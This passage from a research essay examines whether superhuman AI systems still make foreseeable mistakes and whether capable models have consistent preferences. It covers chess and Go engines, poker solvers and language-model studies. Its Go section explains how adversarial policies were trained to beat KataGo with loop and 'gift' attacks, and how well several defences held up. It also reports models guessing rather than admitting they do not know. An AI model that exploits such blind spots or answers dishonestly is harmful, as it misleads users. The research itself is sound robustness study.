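| Connect Four | With solver labels | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver labels | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40.0% |
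| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver labels | 60 of 60 | 100% | 82.9% |

The Connect Four figures make the agents look somewhat worse than they were, because the solver also counts slower wins and faster losses as mistakes. In one sample game of 39 moves, the self-play agent missed the solver's choice eight times. Three of these mistakes only changed how soon the game would end under perfect play, and the other five changed who would win or whether the game would be a draw. The first player opened in the sixth column, which turned a forced win into a forced loss. The second player later made a move that allowed a draw, but the first player then made another losing move. The second player then gave away the win and then the draw. The first player won, as it would have with perfect play from the start, so the result alone doesn't show any of the five mistakes.

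In Chomp, any mistake in a winning position gives the opponent the win. On the 10×11 board, the self-play agent made such a mistake in more than half of its winning positions. On square boards, it matched the solver on every winning turn in the sample games. The first player can win on a square board by taking the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves two equal arms. The player then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Nobody knows a comparably simple rule for rectangular boards in general.

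Kong and colleagues also used the solvers in training, penalizing the network when it gave a low probability to the best moves. On the 10×11 board, the resulting agents played 60 perfect games but found the winning move in only 29 of 35 random positions (82.9%, a rough figure given the small sample). An agent that always plays perfectly from the start never reaches most positions, so it may not learn how to handle them.

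### Why self-play may leave mistakes in place

The researchers' explanation is that a self-play agent learns from a moving and unreliable target. If a player in a lost position wins because its opponent, a copy of the same network, misses the winning reply, training treats the lost position as a good one. The search then uses this wrong estimate in the next round of games, which produces more misleading results.

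In the recorded Connect Four games, the self-play agent won from 14.4% of the positions that the solver classed as lost. In 10×11 Chomp, it won from only 4.3% of such positions, even though it played worse there. But these figures leave out winning positions that the player went on to lose. When a Chomp player gives away a win, the opponent has a winning position on the next turn, so one of the two must lose from a winning position. The agent gave away a win in 537 of 1,021 winning positions, so at least a quarter of those positions must have ended in defeat for the player who held them.

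This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it. Kong and colleagues did not vary network size or the amount of search, so they can't rule out that the agents were too small or too briefly trained. Each Chomp agent trained on about 7,000 games and each Connect Four agent on about 14,000. The paper reports no matches against people, and an agent that opens Connect Four in the wrong column is probably not superhuman. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes remain in the strongest programs, which train on a far larger scale.

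### Games that turn on parity

Zhou and Riis (2022) had already argued in *Impartial Games* that this kind of training would fail on some games even with better settings. Their main example is Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find a winning move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the ones in each column. A position is lost for the player to move exactly when every column has an even number of ones.

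In Nim, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The middle column has an odd number of ones, so the player to move can win by removing two counters from the heap of 3. This leaves 001, 100 and 101, in which every column has an even number of ones.

Neural networks have trouble learning parity (whether a count is odd or even) from examples because partial information is useless. Someone who sees most of a chessboard can make a fair guess at who is ahead, but in Nim, covering one heap can leave no clue. Zhou and Riis found that their agents could handle fewer than 10 heaps, although they had expected such a method to cope with more than 50. They call an agent a "champion" if it gets good results in games from the usual start and an "expert" if it plays correctly in any position. Their agents became champions only on very small boards.

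This failure occurs because the training method doesn't find the rule for perfect play. Limited computation can't explain it, since a person with a pencil can play Nim perfectly. Mathematicians have proved that every position in Chomp, a game from the same family, is equivalent to a single Nim heap, so parity may be part of the trouble there too. Chess and Go depend much less on exact parity.

### Chess and Go endings

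Tests on chess endings give a better idea of what more training can do. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) checked Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, against tablebases, counting only mistakes that changed the result. The table combines the paper's figures for six types of four-piece ending, 20.6 million positions in total.

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with a small search |
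|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10% | 0.8% |
| Strong | 0.2% | 0.003% |

With 400 simulations per move, the strong network made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. It made none in three-piece endings. A few positions needed many more simulations, including one that took about 12,000 before Leela settled on a winning move.

Endings with more pieces are harder. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, tested both engines on endings with up to five pieces. Without search, the engines' networks made mistakes in 1% to 2% of positions overall, but Stockfish's network made mistakes in 9.6% of drawn positions with a queen against a rook. A small search greatly reduced the errors in the four sets of positions where the researchers tried it. They set both engines to a rating of 2850, about the level of the best human players, so neither was at full strength.

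The Go program KataGo did less well on some very difficult puzzles. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested it on 22 endgames from a mathematics book in which White can win by half a point. With its strong network and a small search, KataGo found a winning move 74% of the time. It then played an exact solver from a larger set of easier positions based on these puzzles, and kept the win in 90.8% of the games. Searching longer didn't always help. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo eventually spent almost all its search on a losing move. The puzzles were designed around tiny differences between moves, so KataGo probably makes such mistakes less often in ordinary endgames.

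### Draws and full games of chess

No solver can check the opening and middle of a chess game, so the evidence there is indirect. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, better players should draw more often. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) recounts that Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, called a draw the proper result. But only 25% of the games in his 1886 title match were drawn, compared with more than 75% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches.

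In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may consult engines, wins have almost disappeared. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts draws at around 98% of games in many tournaments. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the world title with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error.

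Nearly perfect play would look like this if chess is a draw, but nobody has proved that it is. If White can force a win, every one of those draws contains a mistake. Even if chess is a draw, a game can be drawn because two mistakes cancelled out, or because both players' engines missed the same winning move.

Matches between engines have far fewer draws than correspondence chess. Stockfish beat Leela in the season 27 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship with 35 wins, 18 losses and 47 draws, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). The two draw rates can't be compared, though, because the championship's organizers choose the openings, which may give one side an advantage that a careful player would never allow.

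The engines play each opening twice, once with each colour, which makes it possible to prove that some mistakes occurred. A perfect player would score at least one point out of two from any pair, because any disadvantage the opening gives it with one colour becomes an advantage with the other. An engine that loses a pair has therefore made at least one mistake that changed a result. Stockfish finished 17 wins ahead, and a single pair can add at most two to that lead, so Leela must have lost at least nine of the 50 pairs and made a mistake that changed a result in each.

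The release notes for Stockfish 18 report that it won four times as many game pairs as it lost against version 17. Those for Stockfish 19, released in 2026, report more than three wins for every loss against version 18. So version 18 still made mistakes that its successor could punish, and version 19 lost some pairs too. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won its 12th title in a row by beating Reckless, a newer rival, in the season 29 final. The score was 59–41, and Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, compares Reckless's 41 points with the 41.5 to 48 that Leela scored in losing the previous six finals. Each new version might be approaching perfect play or might still be far from it, since a match reveals only a minimum number of mistakes.

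### One position, two evaluations

Contradictory evaluations can also reveal errors without a solver. In game 94 of the season 27 final, Stockfish's evaluation indicated a win while Leela's was close to zero, so at least one of them was badly wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looked for similar contradictions within a single engine. It compared Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, on pairs of positions that must have the same value.

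One test swapped White's and Black's positions, which leaves the game the same except for the colours. In 400,000 positions from master games, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.1 in 0.07% of cases. Another test rotated or reflected boards without pawns, where the orientation makes no difference. In 200,000 artificial positions, the evaluation changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When a position has only one legal move, playing it should not affect the evaluation, but the evaluation changed by more than 0.1 in 0.4% of such positions.

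Some errors were large enough to decide a game. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

Searching eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Stockfish 15.1, which searches differently, also failed some tests of each type. An engine could remove the contradictions between mirrored boards by averaging its evaluations of them, but the average might still be wrong. An engine can also misjudge a position and still pick the right move, so the failure rates don't measure how often Leela's play is suboptimal.

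### Why winning does not measure the distance

Before researchers solved Awari, a board game played with seeds, people assumed that the top programs, Marvin and Softwari, were almost perfect. The solution showed that Marvin chose a correct move only 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, as Husna and Müller recount. Results against other imperfect players could not have shown this, because a mistake affects the result only if the opponent takes advantage of it. Successful attacks on KataGo are further evidence that a program with a strong record can have serious weaknesses.

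Mistake rates measured against exact solutions range from about one in 29,000 positions for Leela in four-piece chess endings to more than half of all winning positions for the small agents on 10×11 Chomp. Nobody knows the rate for full games of chess.

Even a low rate of mistakes per move can matter over a whole game. Suppose an engine makes a mistake that changes the result once in every 1,000 moves. The median game in the season 27 final lasted about 79 moves, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). At that length, the engine would make such a mistake in about one game in 13. It could still beat every human player, because people would rarely see how to exploit these mistakes, but a perfect opponent would exploit all of them.

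## Whether superhuman systems still make mistakes people can foresee

A mistake counts against a system's efficiency relative to humans only if people can foresee it and improve on the system's choice, so a mistake that only a perfect opponent would notice doesn't count. Chess engines used to make mistakes people could foresee and now seem to make very few, but Go programs still make them.

### Chess teams of people and computers

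In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. The former world champion Garry Kasparov describes it in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Teams with a human member did better than even the strongest engines playing alone. The amateurs' skill was in directing their computers to analyze the right positions more deeply. Of the distances defined earlier, *c* was clearly greater than *s*, because people knew enough about where engines went wrong to improve their results.

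It is hard to say exactly when human advice stopped adding much to chess engines' play. Arbital's date of around 2016 rests on an impression. Correspondence chess provides indirect evidence, because its players can overrule their engines. If good human advice still added much, the players who gave the best advice would win often, but nearly all games are now draws.

These contests match one human-engine team against another, so they don't show how a team would score against an engine alone. They do suggest that being a better adviser now makes very little difference. Human advice probably lost most of its value gradually between 2005 and the early 2020s, so 2016 is only a reasonable guess.

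### The surrounded loop in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is normally safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

In the attack on KataGo, the attacker builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a closed loop of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the loop but plays elsewhere, and the attacker eventually captures the whole loop. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, notes that KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays high even many moves after the game is irreversibly lost.

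Someone who knows the pattern can predict that KataGo's estimate will be too high and that it will not defend the loop. KataGo therefore fails both parts of the efficiency test, the one on beliefs and the one on choices.

Wang and colleagues found the weakness with a method they call victim-play. Their adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and learned only from its own side of the games. While planning its moves, it could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

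The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and repeated the training. This time the adversary found the loop. Trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Even when KataGo examined roughly 10 million positions before each move, it lost 72% of the games.

The adversary loses to amateurs, but its strategy also works against other leading Go programs, and human experts can use it without a computer's help.

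How much this flaw matters depends on the opponent. Suppose, hypothetically, that loops decide one in 10,000 ordinary games. Human advice about loops would then raise KataGo's win rate in those games by at most 0.01 percentage points. But if an opponent built a loop in every game, the same advice could take KataGo from losing almost every game to winning almost every game.

### Why KataGo misjudges loops

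KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in the forum discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from nearby points, so information needs several layers to cross the board. Such a network could judge whether a group was safe by passing counts of empty neighbouring points from stone to stone. Wu estimated that a simple method like this would work in more than 99.9% of cases, but in a ring-shaped group the counts could go all the way round and include the same points twice. He was more than 70% confident that the main causes were this kind of network and a shortage of examples.

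Wu gives a similar example in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming* (2026). Players can usually tell whether an enclosed empty point will keep a group alive by checking who controls the points diagonally next to it. This rule fails for some loops, which survive although they appear dead. Beginners make this mistake too, but usually understand the exception soon after someone explains it. KataGo has to learn it from many examples, but loops are very rare in the games it plays against itself.

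### Three attempted defences

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness. They expected Go to be a favourable case because Go programs are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and players already try to exploit each other.

KataGo's developer had begun the first defence in December 2022, by starting some of the program's practice games from positions that contained loops. Such games made up 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo, playing without search, beat the original attack in 94.1% of games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

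New attacks did work, including the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a loop. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, and the sacrifice would be pointless even without the rule. Training the gift attack took 6% as much computation as training the KataGo network it defeated.

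The second defence had nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's practice games were against the adversary. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attack it had practised on, but the final adversary still learned to beat the final KataGo, using 26% as much training computation. A separate adversary, which had not trained against the intermediate versions, needed less than 5%.

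For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested the theory that convolutional networks cause the problem. They trained a new program on a vision transformer, a network in which every point on the board can use information from every other point. It trained more slowly than KataGo and was weaker with the same amount of search, but they estimate that it played as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits. The new program also lost to a loop attack. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the new program used 512 visits.

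The table gives the results of the new attacks.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Loop positions in training, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Loop positions in training, December 2023 | Loop | 65,536 | 27% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | Loop | 512 | 81% |
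| Nine rounds, separate adversary | Loop | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | Loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level, so 65,536 visits is about a thousand times as much search as it needs. More search helps but doesn't remove the weakness. The May 2024 network had extra training but did worse in this test than its predecessor, because it faced a different adversary. Testing a program against one attack measures only how badly it can lose to that attack, and a better attack may exist.

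The defences increased the resources needed for an attack. But the loop attacks that beat them differed from earlier ones in ways that hardly matter to a human player, such as the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. Human experts could carry out several of them by hand. KataGo had learned to handle the particular loops it practised on, but not loops in general.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang's team, the network cut the attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%, so the type of network matters to some extent. But these were old attacks. KataGo's training had also stopped an old attack, and then a new one succeeded.

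### KataGo in 2026

Wu told Go Magic that by March 2026, KataGo correctly evaluated the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Loops can differ in size, in the number of empty points around each group and in the number of groups fighting at once, so some combination will always be missing from the training examples.

KataGo's training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes a later transformer design that misreads complicated fights less often. Researchers don't appear to have published new attacks on these networks, so it isn't known how well the networks would resist one. The 2024 transformer program's failure is a reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem.

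In July 2026 the world's best Go player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game, Shin had five hours to think and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to now Finance's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin started that game about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, apparently without using a surrounded loop.

Shin benefited from knowing KataGo's habits. In the second game, the players followed a long and very complicated opening sequence in one corner. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed in Lantz's *Go Lives* (2026), explains that complications usually favour the stronger side, but Shin had memorized the correct replies by studying KataGo's own analysis. KataGo could not take this into account, because its input does not include who its opponent is or what that opponent has studied.

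This is only weak evidence of a foreseeable mistake. Shin had a large head start, and the match lasted just three games. Morse also thinks KataGo played less aggressively than it should have because the organizers had turned down some of its settings for games with a head start. An adviser who knew Shin might have steered KataGo away from that sequence, but nobody knows whether this would have changed the result.

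A famous Go problem from the early 1700s, number 120 in the collection *Igo Hatsuyōron*, provides a clearer example of human help. It contains a chain of more than a dozen stones that the opponent seems able to capture at once, but doing so would be a mistake. Wu found that programs trained only on ordinary games played the problem very badly. He trained KataGo on this one position for a week, and it found moves he had not seen in any earlier analysis. Enthusiasts continued the work for months, using KataGo to test their own ideas. For a while, Wu says, people and KataGo together were a little better than either alone. This resembles freestyle chess in 2005, but for one extraordinary position rather than the whole game.

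### Training against exploitation in poker

Self-play doesn't have to leave such large weaknesses. The attacks on KataGo revealed its exploitability, which is how much an opponent who knows a player's strategy can gain against it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each is slightly exploitable, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, gaining an average of 0.1 points per round. A player who chooses each option a third of the time can't be exploited.

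Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, came close to this ideal in a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their program learned from regret, which is how much more an action would have earned than what the program actually did:

R(*a*) = Σ over rounds of [ payoff of *a* − payoff received ]

Suppose the program plays rock and loses a point to paper. Paper would have drawn, so the regret for paper is 1, and scissors would have won, so the regret for scissors is 2. The program then makes each action's probability proportional to its regret, playing scissors two thirds of the time and paper one third. In the standard method, the program repeats this against itself and keeps a running average of its strategies. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this average provably becomes unexploitable as average regret falls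 to zero.

The poker program applied a faster variant of this method at every decision point in the game, about 3 × 10¹⁴ of them before simplification. Bowling and colleagues skipped the averaging step and used the program's current strategies as the solution. The calculation took about 68 days on 4,800 processor cores. An opponent who knew the final strategy perfectly could gain, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand) per hand. A player who always folds loses three-quarters of a big blind per hand. The perfectly informed opponent could play for a lifetime without being statistically sure of having an edge.

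KataGo's training also uses self-play, but it learns mostly from positions its own games tend to reach. If neither side builds loops, nothing corrects the network's judgement of them. The poker calculation has no such gap, but Go has far too many positions for researchers to apply it directly. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying related methods that approximate the same goal, including one that worked in the board game Stratego, but they didn't test these in Go.

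A strategy that nobody can exploit may still not be efficient, because it can miss gains that people can foresee. In Lantz's example, playing poker perfectly against a drunk tourist means playing badly, because a good player would take risks to win more of the tourist's money. A person who noticed that an opponent folded too often could tell the poker program to bluff more. If the program's goal is to win as much as possible, this advice would improve its expected result.

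### Guessing in language models

Leading language models make a foreseeable mistake even when nobody is trying to trick them. When they don't know a fact, they often give a wrong answer instead of saying they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses rather than declining to answer, among the questions it fails to answer correctly, and calls this the hallucination rate.

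| Model | Setting | Guesses when it can't answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The rate doesn't measure how much each model knows. To use invented numbers, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong 5.9% of the time, while one that answers 40% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest is wrong 6.6% of the time.

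People usually can't tell in advance which answer will be wrong. But they can predict that answers to obscure questions will be wrong too often, and tell the model to answer only when it is fairly sure. How sure it should be depends on the cost of an error. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and "I don't know" scores zero, the model should answer when

probability of being correct > *k* / (1 + *k*)

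If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. If wrong answers lose no points, it should always guess. A model trained on tests without penalties may therefore be right to guess by the standard it was trained on, but wrong to guess by its users' standard. Arbital defines instrumental efficiency by the system's own preferences, so a guess that users consider a mistake may not show that the model is inefficient.

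More capable models don't reliably guess less when they don't know the answer. Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than Gemini 4 Argon on Artificial Analysis's general index but guessed more often. Both models guessed far less than half the time, though, so a leading model can be very capable and still usually admit what it doesn't know.

### Whether general systems will correct themselves

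People who expect advanced AI to become efficient can reply that they didn't mean systems like KataGo. A general system could read a paper about its own weakness, look for a pattern in its defeats or change its training, none of which KataGo can do. It could also use KataGo as a tool, check the board for loops and do its own analysis when it found one. The proof that a superintelligence must be efficient assumes that the system can notice and correct its own errors in this way.

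This is a good reason not to treat KataGo as a model of every future AI. But KataGo's flaw is still evidence against the claim that foreseeable mistakes are easy to remove. People could explain the flaw in a few sentences, yet it remained after years of training on examples of it. Limited effort may be part of the reason, since loops appeared in well under 1% of practice games and Wu spends only an hour or two on KataGo in most weeks. But the flaw also remained after the nine-round experiment, in which almost a fifth of the practice games were against an attacker.

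Language models are more general, and they show that being able to explain a flaw isn't enough to correct it. They can explain why AI systems guess, because people have written a great deal about it, but they still guess. Current models usually can't change their own training to fix this. A future system that controlled its training might do better, if its goal were to answer accurately and not merely to score well.

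Guessing is also easier to correct than KataGo's misjudgement of loops, because a model that doubts an answer can always say that it doesn't know. KataGo can pass, but passing doesn't save a threatened loop, so it has to judge every sort of loop correctly. General systems will probably stop making mistakes that have a safe alternative, like guessing, sooner than mistakes like KataGo's.

The Go attacks may exaggerate how often such mistakes will matter in practice. Wang's adversary played an opponent that couldn't learn from its defeats, whereas developers can update a system once they notice an attack. People might also have exploitable blind spots, but nobody can run the same experiment on them. Still, copies of an AI system often stay unchanged for months while many people use them, which gives an attacker time to practise.

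A direct test would be to have AI agents repair KataGo, using everything people have written about its loop weakness, and then train a new adversary against the repaired program. If amateurs could no longer point out the program's mistakes, that would be evidence that general systems can remove flaws that narrow training leaves in place.

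## Whether AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable

If strong optimization removes inconsistency, as Yudkowsky argues, more capable AI systems should generally be more consistent than weaker ones. Sohl-Dickstein expects no such trend, or even the reverse. Language models are convenient for testing this, because developers release them in several sizes and researchers can put the same question to each one many times. The results seem to contradict each other, largely because researchers have used the word "coherence" for three properties:

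- **Consistent preferences:** a model's choices between outcomes fit a single utility function.
- **Repeatable errors:** when a model gets something wrong, it makes the same mistake on every attempt.
- **Steady pursuit:** a model keeps working toward a goal through a long task.

A system can be consistent in one of these ways without being consistent in the others. For example, a ruler printed a centimetre too short gives the same error every time but has no goals. A builder can finish a two-year project on schedule while having circular preferences about restaurants.

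### Preferences that fit one utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked it to answer A or B for the outcome it preferred. They repeated each pair several times and in both orders, in case the model favoured whichever came first.

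They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for a model that sometimes changes its answer. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two outcomes have averages 1 point apart and each has a spread of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time. If the averages are 3 points apart, it should do so about 98% of the time.

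Larger models fitted this pattern better. The researchers also checked sets of three outcomes for circular preferences. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%.

Larger models also valued gambles in a way that was closer to the expected utility of the possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or placed them in the middle of a programming task.

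This is good evidence that preferences become more consistent as models improve, but a rate just under 1% can still leave many cycles. A set of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million possible triples, so a 1% rate would mean about 200,000 cycles. Someone running a money pump would need only one cycle, provided that the model kept those preferences long enough to trade.

In the same experiments, models chose between $1,000 now and some other amount later, and the larger ones came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the future. But hyperbolic discounting makes choices reverse as time passes, so this trend is evidence against models becoming more consistent as they grow.

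For example, an agent might value a reward by dividing it by one plus the delay in years. It values $150 in a year at $75, so it would rather have $100 now. If the $100 is five years away and the $150 is six years away, it values them at $16.67 and $21.43, so it plans to wait for the $150. Five years later, it changes its mind and takes the $100. People often discount this way too.

### Why a fitted utility function is weak evidence

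If a program always chose the longer of two descriptions, its choices would contain no cycles and a utility function would predict them perfectly, but nobody would conclude that the program wanted any of the outcomes. A utility function that fits well shows that a system's answers follow some ranking, but that ranking may predict little about how the system will act in new situations.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had a language model write a seven-step "ladder" for each one, with the original outcome in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. A ladder about a recession, for instance, might run from a deep slump to a brief slowdown.

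After checks by people and by another model, they kept 100 ladders. Each step competed against 30 fixed comparison statements, with 20 trials for each pair, or about 420,000 choices per model. For every ladder and comparison statement, the researchers recorded how often the model chose the ladder's outcome at each step. A consistent model's record should never fall as the outcome improves:

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ *p*₃ ≤ *p*₄ ≤ *p*₅ ≤ *p*₆ ≤ *p*₇

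If a model chooses step 4 over the comparison statement 50% of the time but step 5 only 48% of the time, that record fails, even if the rate rises at every other step. The table shows the share of each model's 3,000 records that passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
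| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Consistency did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 Mini and barely better than Nano, the smallest version. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much weaker model, scored 60.0% without any reasoning. Reasoning before answering improved the scores of all three GPT-5.4 sizes, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than both larger versions without it. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score by almost nine percentage points.

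Confusion about the ladders can't explain the failures. When offered two steps of the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Yet they sometimes chose step 4 more often than step 5, the better step, when each was paired with the same third outcome.

The test is strict, because a single small dip is enough to fail it. The models did well on a more lenient measure, where the closest pattern that never falls accounted for about 93% of the variation in their choices. The strict test also has a loophole, because a model that chooses the comparison statement at every step produces a flat record, which passes.

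Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58% of its records showed a statistically clear upward trend, the lowest share of any model. Reasoning reduced this share in all three GPT-5.4 models too. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from firmer answers, which give a model fewer chances to contradict itself. Firm answers can be sensible, since someone might prefer saving a life to any improvement in the economy. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model's preferences are finely ordered.

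Mazeika and colleagues compared models across a wide range of ability, while Ajayi and colleagues tested mostly recent ones. Consistency might rise with ability among weak models but depend more on training among stronger ones. The good scores of some small models fit this explanation. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones may make the small models more consistent, but they didn't test this.

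Models' numerical answers can also be inconsistent with each other. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that the person would pay $10 to swap the clock for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked relationships of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize models' answers. The models were judging what a person wanted, so the result mainly concerns agents that shop or negotiate for someone.

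Even when a model's stated preferences fit a utility function, the model may not act on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then had each model write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

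A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the entries could have done better, because entries written after the researchers urged them to try hard won 76.8% of the time. These models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so they responded to some facts about the sponsor's plans.

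For these models, fitted utilities predict answers to A-or-B questions but not how hard a model will work for an outcome. Larger models could therefore have more consistent preferences on Mazeika's test without behaving more like agents that maximize those utilities.

### Errors that repeat across attempts

Hägele and colleagues asked whether a model makes the same mistake every time it attempts a question. They used a standard statistical formula:

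error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = variance / error

This share of the error ranges from 0, when every attempt makes the same error, to 1, when the average answer is correct and all the error comes from variation between attempts. The share can rise even as the total error falls. For example, two models might estimate the length of a plank that is 100 cm long. The small model answers 106 cm and 112 cm equally often, and the large one answers 97 cm and 103 cm equally often.

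| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 109 cm | 100 cm |
| Bias² | 81 | 0 |
| Variance | 9 | 9 |
| Error | 90 | 9 |
| Error-incoherence | 10% | 100% |

The large model has a tenth of the small model's error, and its answers are no more scattered. Its incoherence score is still ten times higher, because it has no bias and all of its remaining error is scatter.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, answering questions about safety (such as how the model would respond to being disconnected), and fixing bugs in real software. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities.

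In the software tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. If the code fails one of four tests on every attempt, error-incoherence is zero when it is always the same test and 75% when it is a random one each time.

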